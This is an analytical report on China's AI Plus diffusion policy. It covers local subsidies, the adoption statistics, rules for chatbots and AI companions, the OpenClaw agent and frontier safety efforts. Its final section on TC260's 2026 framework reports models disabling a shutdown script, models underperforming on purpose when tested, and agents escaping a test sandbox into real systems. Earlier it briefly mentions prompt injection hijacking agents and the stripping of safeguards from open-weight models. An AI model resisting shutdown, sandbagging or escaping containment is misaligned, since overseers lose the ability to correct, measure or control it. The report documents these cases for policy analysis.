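| Langfang, near Beijing (draft, September 2026) | Computing power | Half the cost, up to 1 million yuan a year per recipient; 10 million yuan a year in all |
| Langfang | Tokens (the units of text that models process) | Up to 1 million yuan per recipient; 4 million yuan a year in all |
| Langfang | Data | 2 million yuan a year in all |
| Heilongjiang province | Computing power | Up to half the cost, at most 4 million yuan a year |
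| Guizhou province | Computing power | 30 per cent of the cost |

The sums are small. The three budgets in the table total 16 million yuan, or about $2.4 million, and ten companies claiming the maximum would use up Langfang's annual budget for computing vouchers. SMM expected the different rates to make regions compete for investment, which seems likely because a company can often choose where to register a new project.

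Richer places offer more kinds of support. In October 2026 Jiangsu province announced vouchers for tokens, training data and models. *三张补贴券为AI研发“精准加油”* (许, 2026) reports that companies, universities, research institutes and even one-person companies can apply for the token vouchers. Shanghai's planners promised to subsidise private firms that rent computing power to train or use large models, Yicai, a Chinese business news service, reported in August. City News Service's *Shanghai Unveils 2030 AI Roadmap With 100,000 GPU Clusters, Private Sector Subsidies* describes a separate plan for clusters of about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run most large models. A cluster of that size can train very capable models as well as run factory software, so some of the money spent in the name of diffusion also helps China's frontier laboratories.

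The biggest sums go to chips. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing was planning up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies for semiconductor companies. She expected the government to keep allowing some foreign chips for demanding tasks while Huawei and other domestic suppliers catch up.

Governments also help by finding customers. The manufacturing plan tells officials to use existing policies that favour the first buyers of new machines, materials or programs, and encourages state-owned companies to adopt AI first and open their operations to AI developers. A state-owned steelworks can risk trying an untested system that a private rival would avoid, because its managers answer to the government as well as the market.

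Pilot bases are meant to reduce that risk for everyone else. In *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施“人工智能+”行动*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Liu Zhenzhong, a researcher at an NDRC institute, said that companies find AI hard and expensive to install, and that the bases will let developers improve laboratory technology in real industrial settings before selling it. That should cut the cost of trial and error for each firm. The bases could also help safety, because engineers would find some faults before a system reached hundreds of factories, but Liu talked about cost and speed.

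By the end of June 2026 China had 2,185 EFLOPS (quintillion calculations a second) of computing power for AI, up 177 per cent in a year, according to Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths*. MIIT put the overall utilisation of the country's computing facilities at 71.4 per cent. If that is accurate, most of what local governments and companies built is in use, and the worst fears of empty data centres have not come true so far. But the figure is a national average, so some provinces could still have idle centres.

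### What the adoption figures measure

The government released its fullest set of results at an AI Plus industry conference in Beijing in December 2026. Wei Wei, head of MIIT's science and technology department, gave most of the figures. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports them in English, and the state broadcaster's *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元* (王, 孙 and 杜, 2026) quotes him in Chinese. The number of users comes from an August article in Global Times, a Party-run newspaper.

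| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30 per cent | MIIT, December 2026 | Manufacturers above the official size threshold that use AI |
| Over 600 million | Global Times, August 2026 | Users of generative AI |
| Over 1.2 trillion yuan | MIIT, December 2026 | Size of the core AI industry, which has more than 6,600 companies |
| Over 100 million | MIIT, December 2026 | AI phones, AI computers and other smart devices shipped in the first half of 2026 |

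The 30 per cent figure is the easiest to confuse with the directive's target because Wei used the same Chinese term, 普及率 (penetration rate). He was counting manufacturers, whereas the directive's 70 per cent target is for devices and agents, so his figure doesn't show that China was less than halfway to the target with a year left. It also leaves out farms, shops, hospitals, households and manufacturers with annual revenue below 20 million yuan. Xinhua's English version calls the firms "major", though some may have revenue of only about $3 million. Wei did not say how much AI a firm must use to count, so the figure may treat a factory with one AI inspection camera the same as one that AI runs from end to end. Global Times had already reported a rate above 30 per cent in August, so the published figure gives no evidence of a rise in the months before the conference.

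The user figure amounts to about 43 per cent of China's 1.41 billion people. Global Times did not say who counted the users or how often someone must use generative AI to be included, so the total could include people who have asked a chatbot only one question. The target covers new smart devices and agents, and a person could be counted as a user without owning such a device or using an agent.

Shipments come closest to the directive's wording, because its list of devices includes AI phones and computers. But shipments count new products leaving factories, while a penetration rate requires the number of devices in use as a share of some total, which Wei did not give. Shipments may also include exported devices, and they don't include agents.

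The size of the industry measures AI companies' output and is weak evidence of how many customers use their products or how well those products work. It also depends on how statisticians define the "core" industry. Shanghai's 394 larger AI companies alone had output of more than 637 billion yuan in 2025, and Guangdong put its core AI industry at over 300 billion. Together that would be more than three quarters of the national total, which leaves implausibly little for Beijing, Zhejiang and the rest of the country, so Shanghai probably uses a broader definition.

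The US Census Bureau's business survey found about 22 per cent of American firms using AI in 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that August. This figure is not directly comparable with MIIT's 30 per cent, which covers manufacturers above a revenue threshold. The bureau surveys businesses of all sizes in nearly every sector, and most American businesses are small. Larger firms usually adopt new software earlier, so a survey that excludes small firms will show higher use even if adoption is equal in the two countries. A fair comparison would need manufacturers of similar size in both countries and the same definition of AI use.

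All the Chinese figures come from the government or from state media, and neither Xinhua nor the state broadcaster explained how MIIT collected its data. MIIT has also said that Chinese models were handling more than 500 trillion tokens a day by June 2026. That number is harder to inflate with a generous definition of "user", but a small number of heavy users could account for much of it. Arcesati suggests judging whether AI Plus has worked by productivity per worker in each industry, which she thinks would be more informative than a count of robots.

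### Copying, bubbles and the October 2026 guidelines

Officials who are rewarded for following national signals tend to do the same things. Chen told CNA that every national wave brings similar local waves. She also noted that regions start from different industries and develop their own strengths over time, so copying need not last. There is some evidence of this in Hubei province, which has built on its older optical-components industry to supply AI data centres, and in Anhui, which has focused on chips. But Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong have all written "global AI competitiveness" into their plans for 2026 to 2030.

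The clearest count of copying in local plans comes from another industry, the low-altitude economy, meaning businesses built around civilian drones and air taxis. A research institute run by Yicai found that 257 of 291 cities list it in their five-year plans, compared with 23 in the previous round. Few of those cities can have an advantage in air taxis. AI is even easier to add to a plan, because almost every city has some industry that could use it.

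The central government knows about the problem. The manufacturing plan had already warned against "rat race" competition (内卷式竞争), in which too many similar companies fight over one market until none of them makes money. On 9 October 2026 the Party leadership and the State Council went further in joint guidelines on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology. The two bodies told local governments to choose industries that suit local conditions and to build up new industries before dismantling old ones. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026) highlighted the guidelines' warnings against blind investment, hollowed-out industry and "swarm-like" rushes into high technology.

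Xi had warned against rushes and bubbles in March 2024. The Party and the State Council added that they will hold officials responsible when blind investment causes major losses. At a briefing on 20 October, Ren Zhongbao of the NDRC said that local governments must show they have the right conditions before choosing an industry. The NDRC will make its provincial branches control the plans that cities and counties write, and it is preparing a scheme to spread out hydrogen projects, where some investment has been excessive.

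The guidelines do not slow AI Plus. In item 10, the Party and the State Council ordered officials to implement it "fully" and to speed up the use of connected cars, AI phones and computers, and humanoid robots. They also called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI stays "safe, reliable, and controllable". The State Council had used nearly the same words in the directive 14 months earlier. Of the two orders, only the one on investment comes with a named punishment.

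Beijing can hold officials personally responsible for an AI policy when it wants to, and here it did so to protect public money. This suggests that in late 2026 the leadership saw wasted investment as a more immediate threat to AI Plus than dangerous AI. It does not prove that leaders care less about dangerous AI than about waste, because officials can already be punished for industrial accidents and other disasters under other rules. A city that has to justify its projects may also start fewer of them, which would slow the spread of AI a little for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

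### If it works too well

In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues that success could be harder for Beijing to handle than failure. The plan could disappoint, he writes, if venture capital is too scarce at a time when local governments are short of money, if competition between those governments wastes much of the available funding, or if the technology hits unexpected limits. Beijing would then have to look for another way to revive the economy.

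If AI spreads as fast as the directive demands, Singer expects different problems. Companies could cut jobs faster than workers can find new ones or the government can respond. In the short term, he is most concerned about science and engineering graduates of good universities, whose jobs could disappear. A student who enters university at 18 could find at 22 that the field has changed completely. If many of these graduates cannot find work, the Party would face a threat to social stability that its own policy had made worse. Singer suggests that each percentage point of growth from AI could bring a matching rise in disruption.

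That last claim is a conjecture, because he offers no employment data to support it. The effect on employment depends largely on whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive, and on how quickly new kinds of work appear. Singer accepts that AI could create many white-collar jobs that nobody can yet imagine, and he credits the government with planning to reform university courses. The official figures do not settle the matter either, because MIIT's 30 per cent would be the same whether a manufacturer using AI to inspect parts had cut its inspectors, moved them to other work or hired more people to meet new orders.

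Chinese officials take the risk of job losses seriously. Singer reports that experts working with TC260, the body that writes China's cybersecurity standards, have discussed falling demand for labour alongside emotional dependence on AI companions and the misuse of models to make biological weapons. Arcesati also saw unemployment slowly entering official debate. The State Council's directive had called for assessments of the risk to jobs.

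The manufacturing plan does little to follow up on that call. The ministries ordered more training in AI skills and asked shipbuilders to adopt labour-saving methods, but they included nothing for workers who lose their jobs. Shanghai wants 600 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers by 2028. Singer and Sheehan both mention a rumoured NDRC study of the problem, but the officials putting AI into factories have targets for robots and agents and none for employment.

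Singer's best example of what the state might do comes from the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. During the 2025 exam, Chinese technology companies had to switch off some AI functions nationwide for four days to prevent cheating. The shutdown was brief, and exam cheating is a far simpler problem than mass unemployment. But it happened on schedule, because the authorities saw a threat to an institution that most families depend on. If AI Plus began to put large numbers of graduates out of work, Beijing would have a strong motive to slow it down, whatever its leaders thought about frontier risk.

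## The rules that govern AI products in use

The exam-time shutdown was possible because Chinese regulators already controlled consumer AI tightly. Since 2022 they have written narrow rules for one kind of product after another, which, unlike the AI Plus directive, bind companies. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the main ones. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, on deep synthesis (deepfakes and other synthetic media) in January 2023, and on generative AI in August 2023. The rules are cumulative, so a single product can fall under all of them.

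New AI rules have come faster since AI Plus began. An official at the China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the country's internet statistics, has counted around 20 AI regulations since June 2025, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026).

### One chatbot, from training data to takedown

Suppose a company wants to offer a general-purpose chatbot to the Chinese public. It has to do roughly the following.

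1. Filter the training data and label it by a standard method.
2. Write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language the chatbot supports and every kind of content it generates, and update the bank at least once a month. Staff put the questions to the model and check whether the answers are "safe", as Colville of the China Media Project explains.
3. Carry out a security assessment and complete the CAC filing that every model needs before launch. The company also files its algorithm under the 2022 rules.
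4. Verify users' real identities and label what the chatbot generates. Since September 2025 the labels have had to include a notice that people can see and a marker in the file's metadata.
5. Moderate the output after launch and run a complaints channel. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its first opinion on AI disputes, summarised in Qazinform's *China issues first judicial rules for AI-related disputes*. Under the opinion, a provider may be liable for output that damages someone's reputation or privacy if it fails to act after a valid notice. A user who deliberately prompts the system to produce harmful content is also responsible.

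Some developers also face an ethics review, under a procedure that ten government departments issued in spring 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by Duan, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains that outside experts review three kinds of research: systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health; models able to mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. A product can skip the expert stage if it has already gone through another approval that includes ethics conditions.

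The rules are weakest after a model is approved. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reported for Euronews that the government's safety and content reviews do not cover changes made after release. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. A developer elsewhere could remove the safeguards from a model that had passed every test.

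### What the test questions look for

The question bank comes from the standard with the 31 risks, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Colville examined what the standard's first heading, violations of "core socialist values", covers by looking at sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard helped write. The sample set treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". In the set, academic research and public artworks can count as extremism. When he put the sample question about Taiwan to a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, it replied that there was no "democratization process" in Taiwan. The sample set was sold as a supplement and is not part of the standard, so other developers may write different questions.

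Colville doesn't break down the 31 risks, but the technical document that preceded the standard, which TC260 issued in February 2024, also lists 31 and sorts them into five groups.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 |
| Discrimination | 9 |
| Commercial offences, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services | 2 |

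The first eight include narrowly political items, such as subversion, separatism and damage to the national image, but also pornography and false information. Only one of the 31 refers to people's physical or mental health, and none is about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. TC260 told developers in a general passage to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making biological or chemical weapons, but it left these off the list that the questions have to cover.

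The document also required at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups but only 20 for each of the others, and a model passed if 90 per cent of its sampled answers were acceptable. One of Chongqing's two binding goals uses the same figure, so the city probably adopted the existing pass mark as a target. The company in the example could meet the 2024 document's requirements with a model that handled Taiwan carefully but explained how to culture a pathogen, as long as the company met its other legal duties. Colville's jailbreaks of two leading chatbots suggest that some companies are in roughly that position.

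### Companions: promoted in 2025, restricted in 2026

A company that adds a virtual girlfriend to its chatbot is subject to the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), which came out on 10 April and took effect on 15 July. The State Council's 2025 directive had asked for faster development of "companionship-type" apps. Dong and Wang (2026) quote that phrase in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* and trace the new rules back to the directive. Four months after the directive, regulators released a draft that would restrict such services. The CAC issued the final version with the police ministry, the market regulator, MIIT and the NDRC, which coordinates AI Plus.

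The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking in order to keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Customer service, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they do the same. The main duties are these:

- No company may offer a virtual partner or virtual relative to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion.
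- Companies must identify young users and move them to a minors' mode with time limits and reminders about reality. Parents can receive risk alerts, block particular characters and cap spending.
- Every user must know that they are talking to an AI. After each two hours of continuous use, the service must remind them how long they have been there.
- Users who show signs of dependence get a pop-up as well. Companies may not make it a goal to replace people's social lives or to encourage addiction.
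- If someone shows clear signs of suicide or is facing a serious financial loss, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- A user who asks to leave must be able to leave at once, and the bot may not keep the conversation going to stop them.

Under the rules, the two-hour reminder applies to all users, and only the pop-up depends on signs of addiction. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* and Latham & Watkins both wrongly describe the reminder as a measure for users who seem addicted.

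The July rules do not forbid companies to clone a real person without consent, although Le Courrier du Vietnam's *La Chine adopte de nouvelles orientations* (2026) reported that they do. The consent requirement comes from draft rules on "digital virtual humans", which the CAC put out for comment in April 2026. Under the draft, a company would need a person's separate consent before using their sensitive personal information to build a digital double, and would have to delete the double if the person withdrew consent. In September, the Supreme People's Court reached a similar result under existing law. Judges may treat an unauthorised digital likeness, or the use of someone's voice to train an imitation, as a violation of that person's rights, and close relatives can sue over a recreation of someone who has died.

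Enforcement depends more on assessments and app stores than on fines. A company must assess its service and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, after a major technical change, and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. This partly closes the gap that Hajdari described, but only for AI companions. App stores must check the paperwork before they list the product. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, and applies only when a user has suffered physical harm. That is a trivial amount for ByteDance or Alibaba, but regulators can also order a company to shut the service down.

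The large companies did not wait for that. Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. On 15 July Alibaba closed Qianwen's companion service, and ByteDance discontinued Doubao's, giving users three months to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang. Sixth Tone found that other chatbots gained users from the closures and began to ask for identity documents. Some users therefore moved to specialised apps, where ages are easier to check.

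Regulators had reasons beyond politics. Xinhua (2026) cited a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 per cent said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. Earlier scandals had involved sexual content. In 2023 MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores, and its product manager said that 80 per cent of users had steered their companions into suggestive or explicit conversations. California acted on similar concerns in 2025, when it passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and intervene.

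Regulators softened the rules on human-like AI before making them final. The December draft would have banned services that imitate an elderly user's relatives, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. The final text requires companies to guide elderly users and warn them of risks, and it encourages the growth of AI companionship for the old. Such products are useful in an ageing country where many people live alone, but a lonely pensioner can be as easy to manipulate as a teenager. Dong and Wang criticise the regulators for identifying vulnerable users only by age, and want the rules to consider a person's mental state too.

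### OpenClaw and the subsidy race

In early 2026 China's government promoted an AI product and warned against it within days. The product, OpenClaw, is an open-source AI agent written by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. With the right permissions it can book flights, sort email and run programs on its owner's computer. It appeared online in November 2025 and became a craze in China, where people call it "Lobster". Global Times reported that MIIT issued an alert as early as 5 February because badly configured copies were easy to attack and could leak data.

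Local governments began offering money for OpenClaw a month later. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, proposed the first package, according to Baptista's Reuters report *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies, despite Beijing's security concerns*. Its draft measures, published on 7 March, include subsidies and financing of up to 10 million yuan for companies that build notable OpenClaw applications. "One-person companies", whose founder is the only shareholder, would get free computing power and cheap offices. The district presented the package as part of an "AI plus" action plan.

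Other places followed within days. Hefei's high-tech zone offered up to 10 million yuan in computing vouchers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, and Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for robotics and industrial uses, according to Fortune (2026). In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026) counted six districts that offered nearly identical packages of up to 20 million yuan per recipient in a single week, which is the kind of copying that Chen described to CNA.

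The warnings came in the same week.

- On 10 March the national computer emergency response team said that attackers could take full control of OpenClaw because it has wide permissions and weak default settings. Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) reports that the team cited cases that had already happened, including prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent.
- On 11 March MIIT's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts". Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) lists some of them, such as installing official updates, limiting exposure to the internet and giving the agent as few permissions as possible.
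- Government agencies and state-owned companies were reportedly told not to install it on work devices, according to China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom*.

MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) reads the alerts as an attempt to cool the OpenClaw craze. Local promotion did conflict with the alerts, since Longgang offered its money after MIIT's first alert and under the AI Plus label. As Sheehan's account would predict, local officials responded faster to the signal to promote agents than to the signal to be careful.

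It was also milder than the headlines implied. The incentives in the Longgang package were still only proposals, open for comment until 6 April. Beijing and Shanghai issued no OpenClaw incentives in that round. The security agencies mostly explained how to run the software safely and did not ask the districts to withdraw their offers, which China Policy took as tacit permission to experiment. Not all officials avoided the tool. Shenzhen Government Online described a version nicknamed "Government Lobster", which runs inside the government's own network with the security of its existing cloud.

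### The agent guidelines of May 2026

Two months later, on 8 May, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT tried to combine both messages in their implementation opinions on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) links the opinions to the AI Plus push, and Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) calls them a step towards the 70 per cent target for 2027. In Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026), the CAC warns that giving agents so much autonomy and access risks privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and malfunction.

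The agent opinions put safety higher than the directive did. Safety and controllability come last among the directive's general principles but first of four in the opinions, which the newsletter Sinocism has translated. The three bodies also call safe, reliable and trustworthy agents a "bottom-line" requirement from research to promotion. The order of items in a list is weak evidence, but Chinese officials choose it with care.

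The opinions tell officials to support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, the media and public security. Developers should build tools that detect an agent breaking its rules, interrupt it, block it and repair the damage. Of all the product rules, this one comes closest to addressing the problem of an AI that people cannot stop. Officials are also to introduce agents "from the easy to the difficult", as in the factory guide. But this is another Opinions document, without penalties of its own, and the mandatory standards did not yet exist when the three bodies issued it. The rules for AI companions bind companies more tightly, although an agent with access to someone's bank account can do damage much faster than a companion can.

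### The missing AI law

China still has no general AI law. In 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the State Council said it would work towards one, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Earlier plans included a standalone law, but later work turned towards the "healthy development" of AI within existing law, according to Chambers, a legal directory.

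Reports on the State Council's legislative plan for 2026, released on 11 May, conflict because the plan supports two readings. In the preface, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). But an AI law is no longer among the 14 draft laws it intended to send to the legislature that year, nor is it on the longer list of drafts in preparation. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that the legislature has kept the subject in its own plans for 2025 and 2026, though no official draft has appeared.

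Officials have repeatedly promised to speed up work on AI legislation. In March 2026 the justice minister spoke of accelerating research on it. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the government would speed up a "basic and comprehensive" law, along with narrower laws on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported this and noted that China had no national AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) shows that the legislature's standing committee ended a session three days later without passing one, though it adopted laws on corruption and Antarctica and amended 15 others.

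The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article that requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. The article gives companies no detailed duties.

The delay to the national AI law could mean that Beijing doesn't want to burden the industry. There is some support for this in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), in which two prominent law scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, argued that lawmakers should for now concentrate on removing barriers to AI development. They also defended writing rules for particular sectors first and a national law once there is experience to build on. Waiting for that experience is also a reasonable explanation for the delay, since other countries have struggled to write one law that suits both hospital software and chatbots. The choice of the NDRC to announce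 the plans hints that growth will be an important aim of the law.

### Safety first, or safe enough for everyone to use

This evidence gives supporters of the reversal claim a good case. China checks chatbots before release, and its regulators have made some of the country's richest companies give up a popular product. They restricted a use that the State Council had asked for less than a year earlier. The government would not have discouraged teenagers from talking to AI for hours a day if it cared only about the 70 per cent target.

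Sceptics answer that the rules are there to make mass adoption acceptable to the public. The regulators' own words help them. The companion measures begin with the healthy development of the industry, and they promise the same "inclusive and prudent" supervision as item 14 of the directive. Chen Liang, a law school dean in Chongqing, told Xinhua that the rules would help the industry upgrade. Zhi and Dai wanted protections for the public partly in order to sustain trust in AI. Use has not suffered either. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026, 98 million more than six months before, during the period when most of the 20 or so regulations appeared. (The figure of 600 million that Global Times gave in August seems to match the December total.)

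Growth in users does not show that the rules were weak, because nobody knows how many users there would have been without them. The rules could also be meant both to protect people and to encourage adoption. Food and medicine regulation made products safer even though it was partly meant to keep people buying them. Beijing's motives matter mainly for predicting what it will do when a safety measure would slow adoption and the public isn't asking for that measure.

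The rules on AI companions are weak evidence on whether Beijing puts AI development before safety, because the harm was visible and parents were already worried. A contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* argues that the state usually tolerates uncertainty when a technology is new, and often delays sweeping rules until problems become highly visible and politically salient. The contributor says the early internet economy developed this way and sees a similar approach to generative AI. OpenClaw fits this pattern only partly. MIIT warned about it before the subsidies began, but regulators only gave advice and did not act against the local subsidy offers.

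For political content, by contrast, a company must show the CAC that its model gives acceptable answers before the public can use it. The Chinese state can therefore test models before release for dangers it considers serious enough, but its national tests have so far mainly covered politics, discrimination and personal rights. Waiting for visible harm is workable for companion apps, whose effects build up over months and across many users, but it would be a bad approach to a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the first visible case could be the disaster.

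## What China does about the dangers of its most capable models

For frontier risks, China relies mostly on company pledges, official guidance and voluntary tests. A chatbot that fails its content review can't launch, but no comparable rule blocks a model that turns out to be good at cyberattacks. The pledges, guidance and tests have grown quickly since 2024. The reversal claim depends more on them than on the rules for chatbots and AI companions, which deal with other harms.

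### Promises by seventeen companies

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), announced them. An industry alliance guided by MIIT had led the drafting. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had signed at a summit in Seoul that May, inspired the drafters. Some of the wording is identical. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others.

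Under both sets of commitments, companies promise to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find severe threats. They also promise to be open about what their models can do and where they fail, and to set up internal structures responsible for safety. The other commitments differ between the two sets.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | British and South Korean governments | CAICT and an industry alliance, both linked to MIIT |
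| Red lines for dangerous capabilities | Central to the text | None |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed |
| Open-source models | No specific commitment | Appropriate safety measures |

The most important omission is red lines, which are capabilities that a company names in advance, together with what it will do if a model reaches them. A developer might, for instance, commit to withholding any model that can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Without such a line, a signatory could find that ability during red-teaming, disclose it and release the model anyway. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This possible explanation would fit a government that put growth first.

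The commitments are voluntary and carry no legal penalties. MIIT's involvement gives them some weight, since a company that hopes to appear on the ministry's list of benchmark AI firms has a reason not to embarrass it. Singer also notes that in 2019 and 2020 the same alliance produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge, which later formed the basis of binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 commitments could likewise be an early version of a law, but no such law had appeared nearly two years later.

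The Seoul signatories agreed to publish safety policies for their most advanced models, but AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. Companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. They include Naver of South Korea, Cohere of Canada and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company.

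At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, Chinese companies signed a version of the domestic commitments with slightly more about frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek, by then the Chinese developer best known abroad, did not sign.

### A safety institute that does not test models

The second version came out under the name of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes. The "association" in its English name is a "network" in the Chinese, which is more accurate. Tsinghua University supplies its address and phone number. The other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last of these, another MIIT body, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest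 (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, were surprised by its membership and suggest that it may represent the development side.

CnAISDA's leading figures are well connected. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan advises the State Council. But the organisation mainly does diplomacy, has no regulatory power and does not test models. Britain's institute can't block a release either, but its staff test models for dangerous abilities.

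At its launch, CnAISDA called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. These thresholds are similar to the red lines that the companies' commitments left out. But someone has to measure models against them, and CnAISDA lacked staff and a budget of its own and had no website in Chinese in October 2025.

Singer and colleagues based their paper on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. They found that growth is the leaders' immediate priority and concluded that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a part in global discussions. Interviews can support this judgement about motives but cannot prove it. The researchers also consider the organisation a real victory for Chinese experts who had warned about catastrophic risks for years, and whose standing at home should rise as they become more visible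 abroad.

Chinese and foreign researchers seem to have had some contact over AI safety. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, two of CnAISDA's leaders, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in a forum on frontier and agent safety at the July 2026 Shanghai conference, as did the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Washington has made such exchanges harder. In March 2025 it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers expected it to discourage contact.

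### Three versions of the safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official account of what China considers dangerous about AI. TC260, the cybersecurity standards body, has published a new version every September since 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote the third version, released on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the CAC and with help from state research centres and companies.

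The 2024 version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework treated loss of control as a remote possibility, an extreme case in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as more like a "declaration" of goals and principles. In a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said that the 2025 version changed the objective from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which he called a "major leap".

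By 2026 TC260 was describing things that had already happened. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the drafters cite industry reports of three kinds of behaviour:

- A model told to shut down kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Models that recognised a test deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.
- Models trying to raise their test scores broke out of their isolated environment and into real systems outside.

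TC260 named no companies, but the last case resembles the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. TC260 also warned that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and said people should watch whether its speed and direction could exceed human foresight and control. These warnings are far more specific than anything in the AI Plus directive.

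**Cyberattack.** In the 2026 version, TC260 distinguished three problems. AI lets unskilled attackers carry out complex operations by describing what they want in ordinary language. Defences that rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks may fail against attacks that adapt. And an agent pursuing a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a system that blocks it, which is harder for regulators to deal with because there may be no criminal to find.

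The 2025 version covers the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as the Carnegie Endowment noted that October. According to a commentary in the Korean news site OhmyNews, the 2026 version includes all the catastrophic dangers that American lawmakers discuss. Other parts of the government have moved more slowly. The official white paper on arms control, released in late 2025, raised the use of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but not other weapons risks or cyber misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

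**Open-weight release.** TC260 acknowledged that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of an open model, and that the developer can't then repair every copy. It also criticised closed models because their makers alone set the safety rules and outsiders find the models hard to audit.

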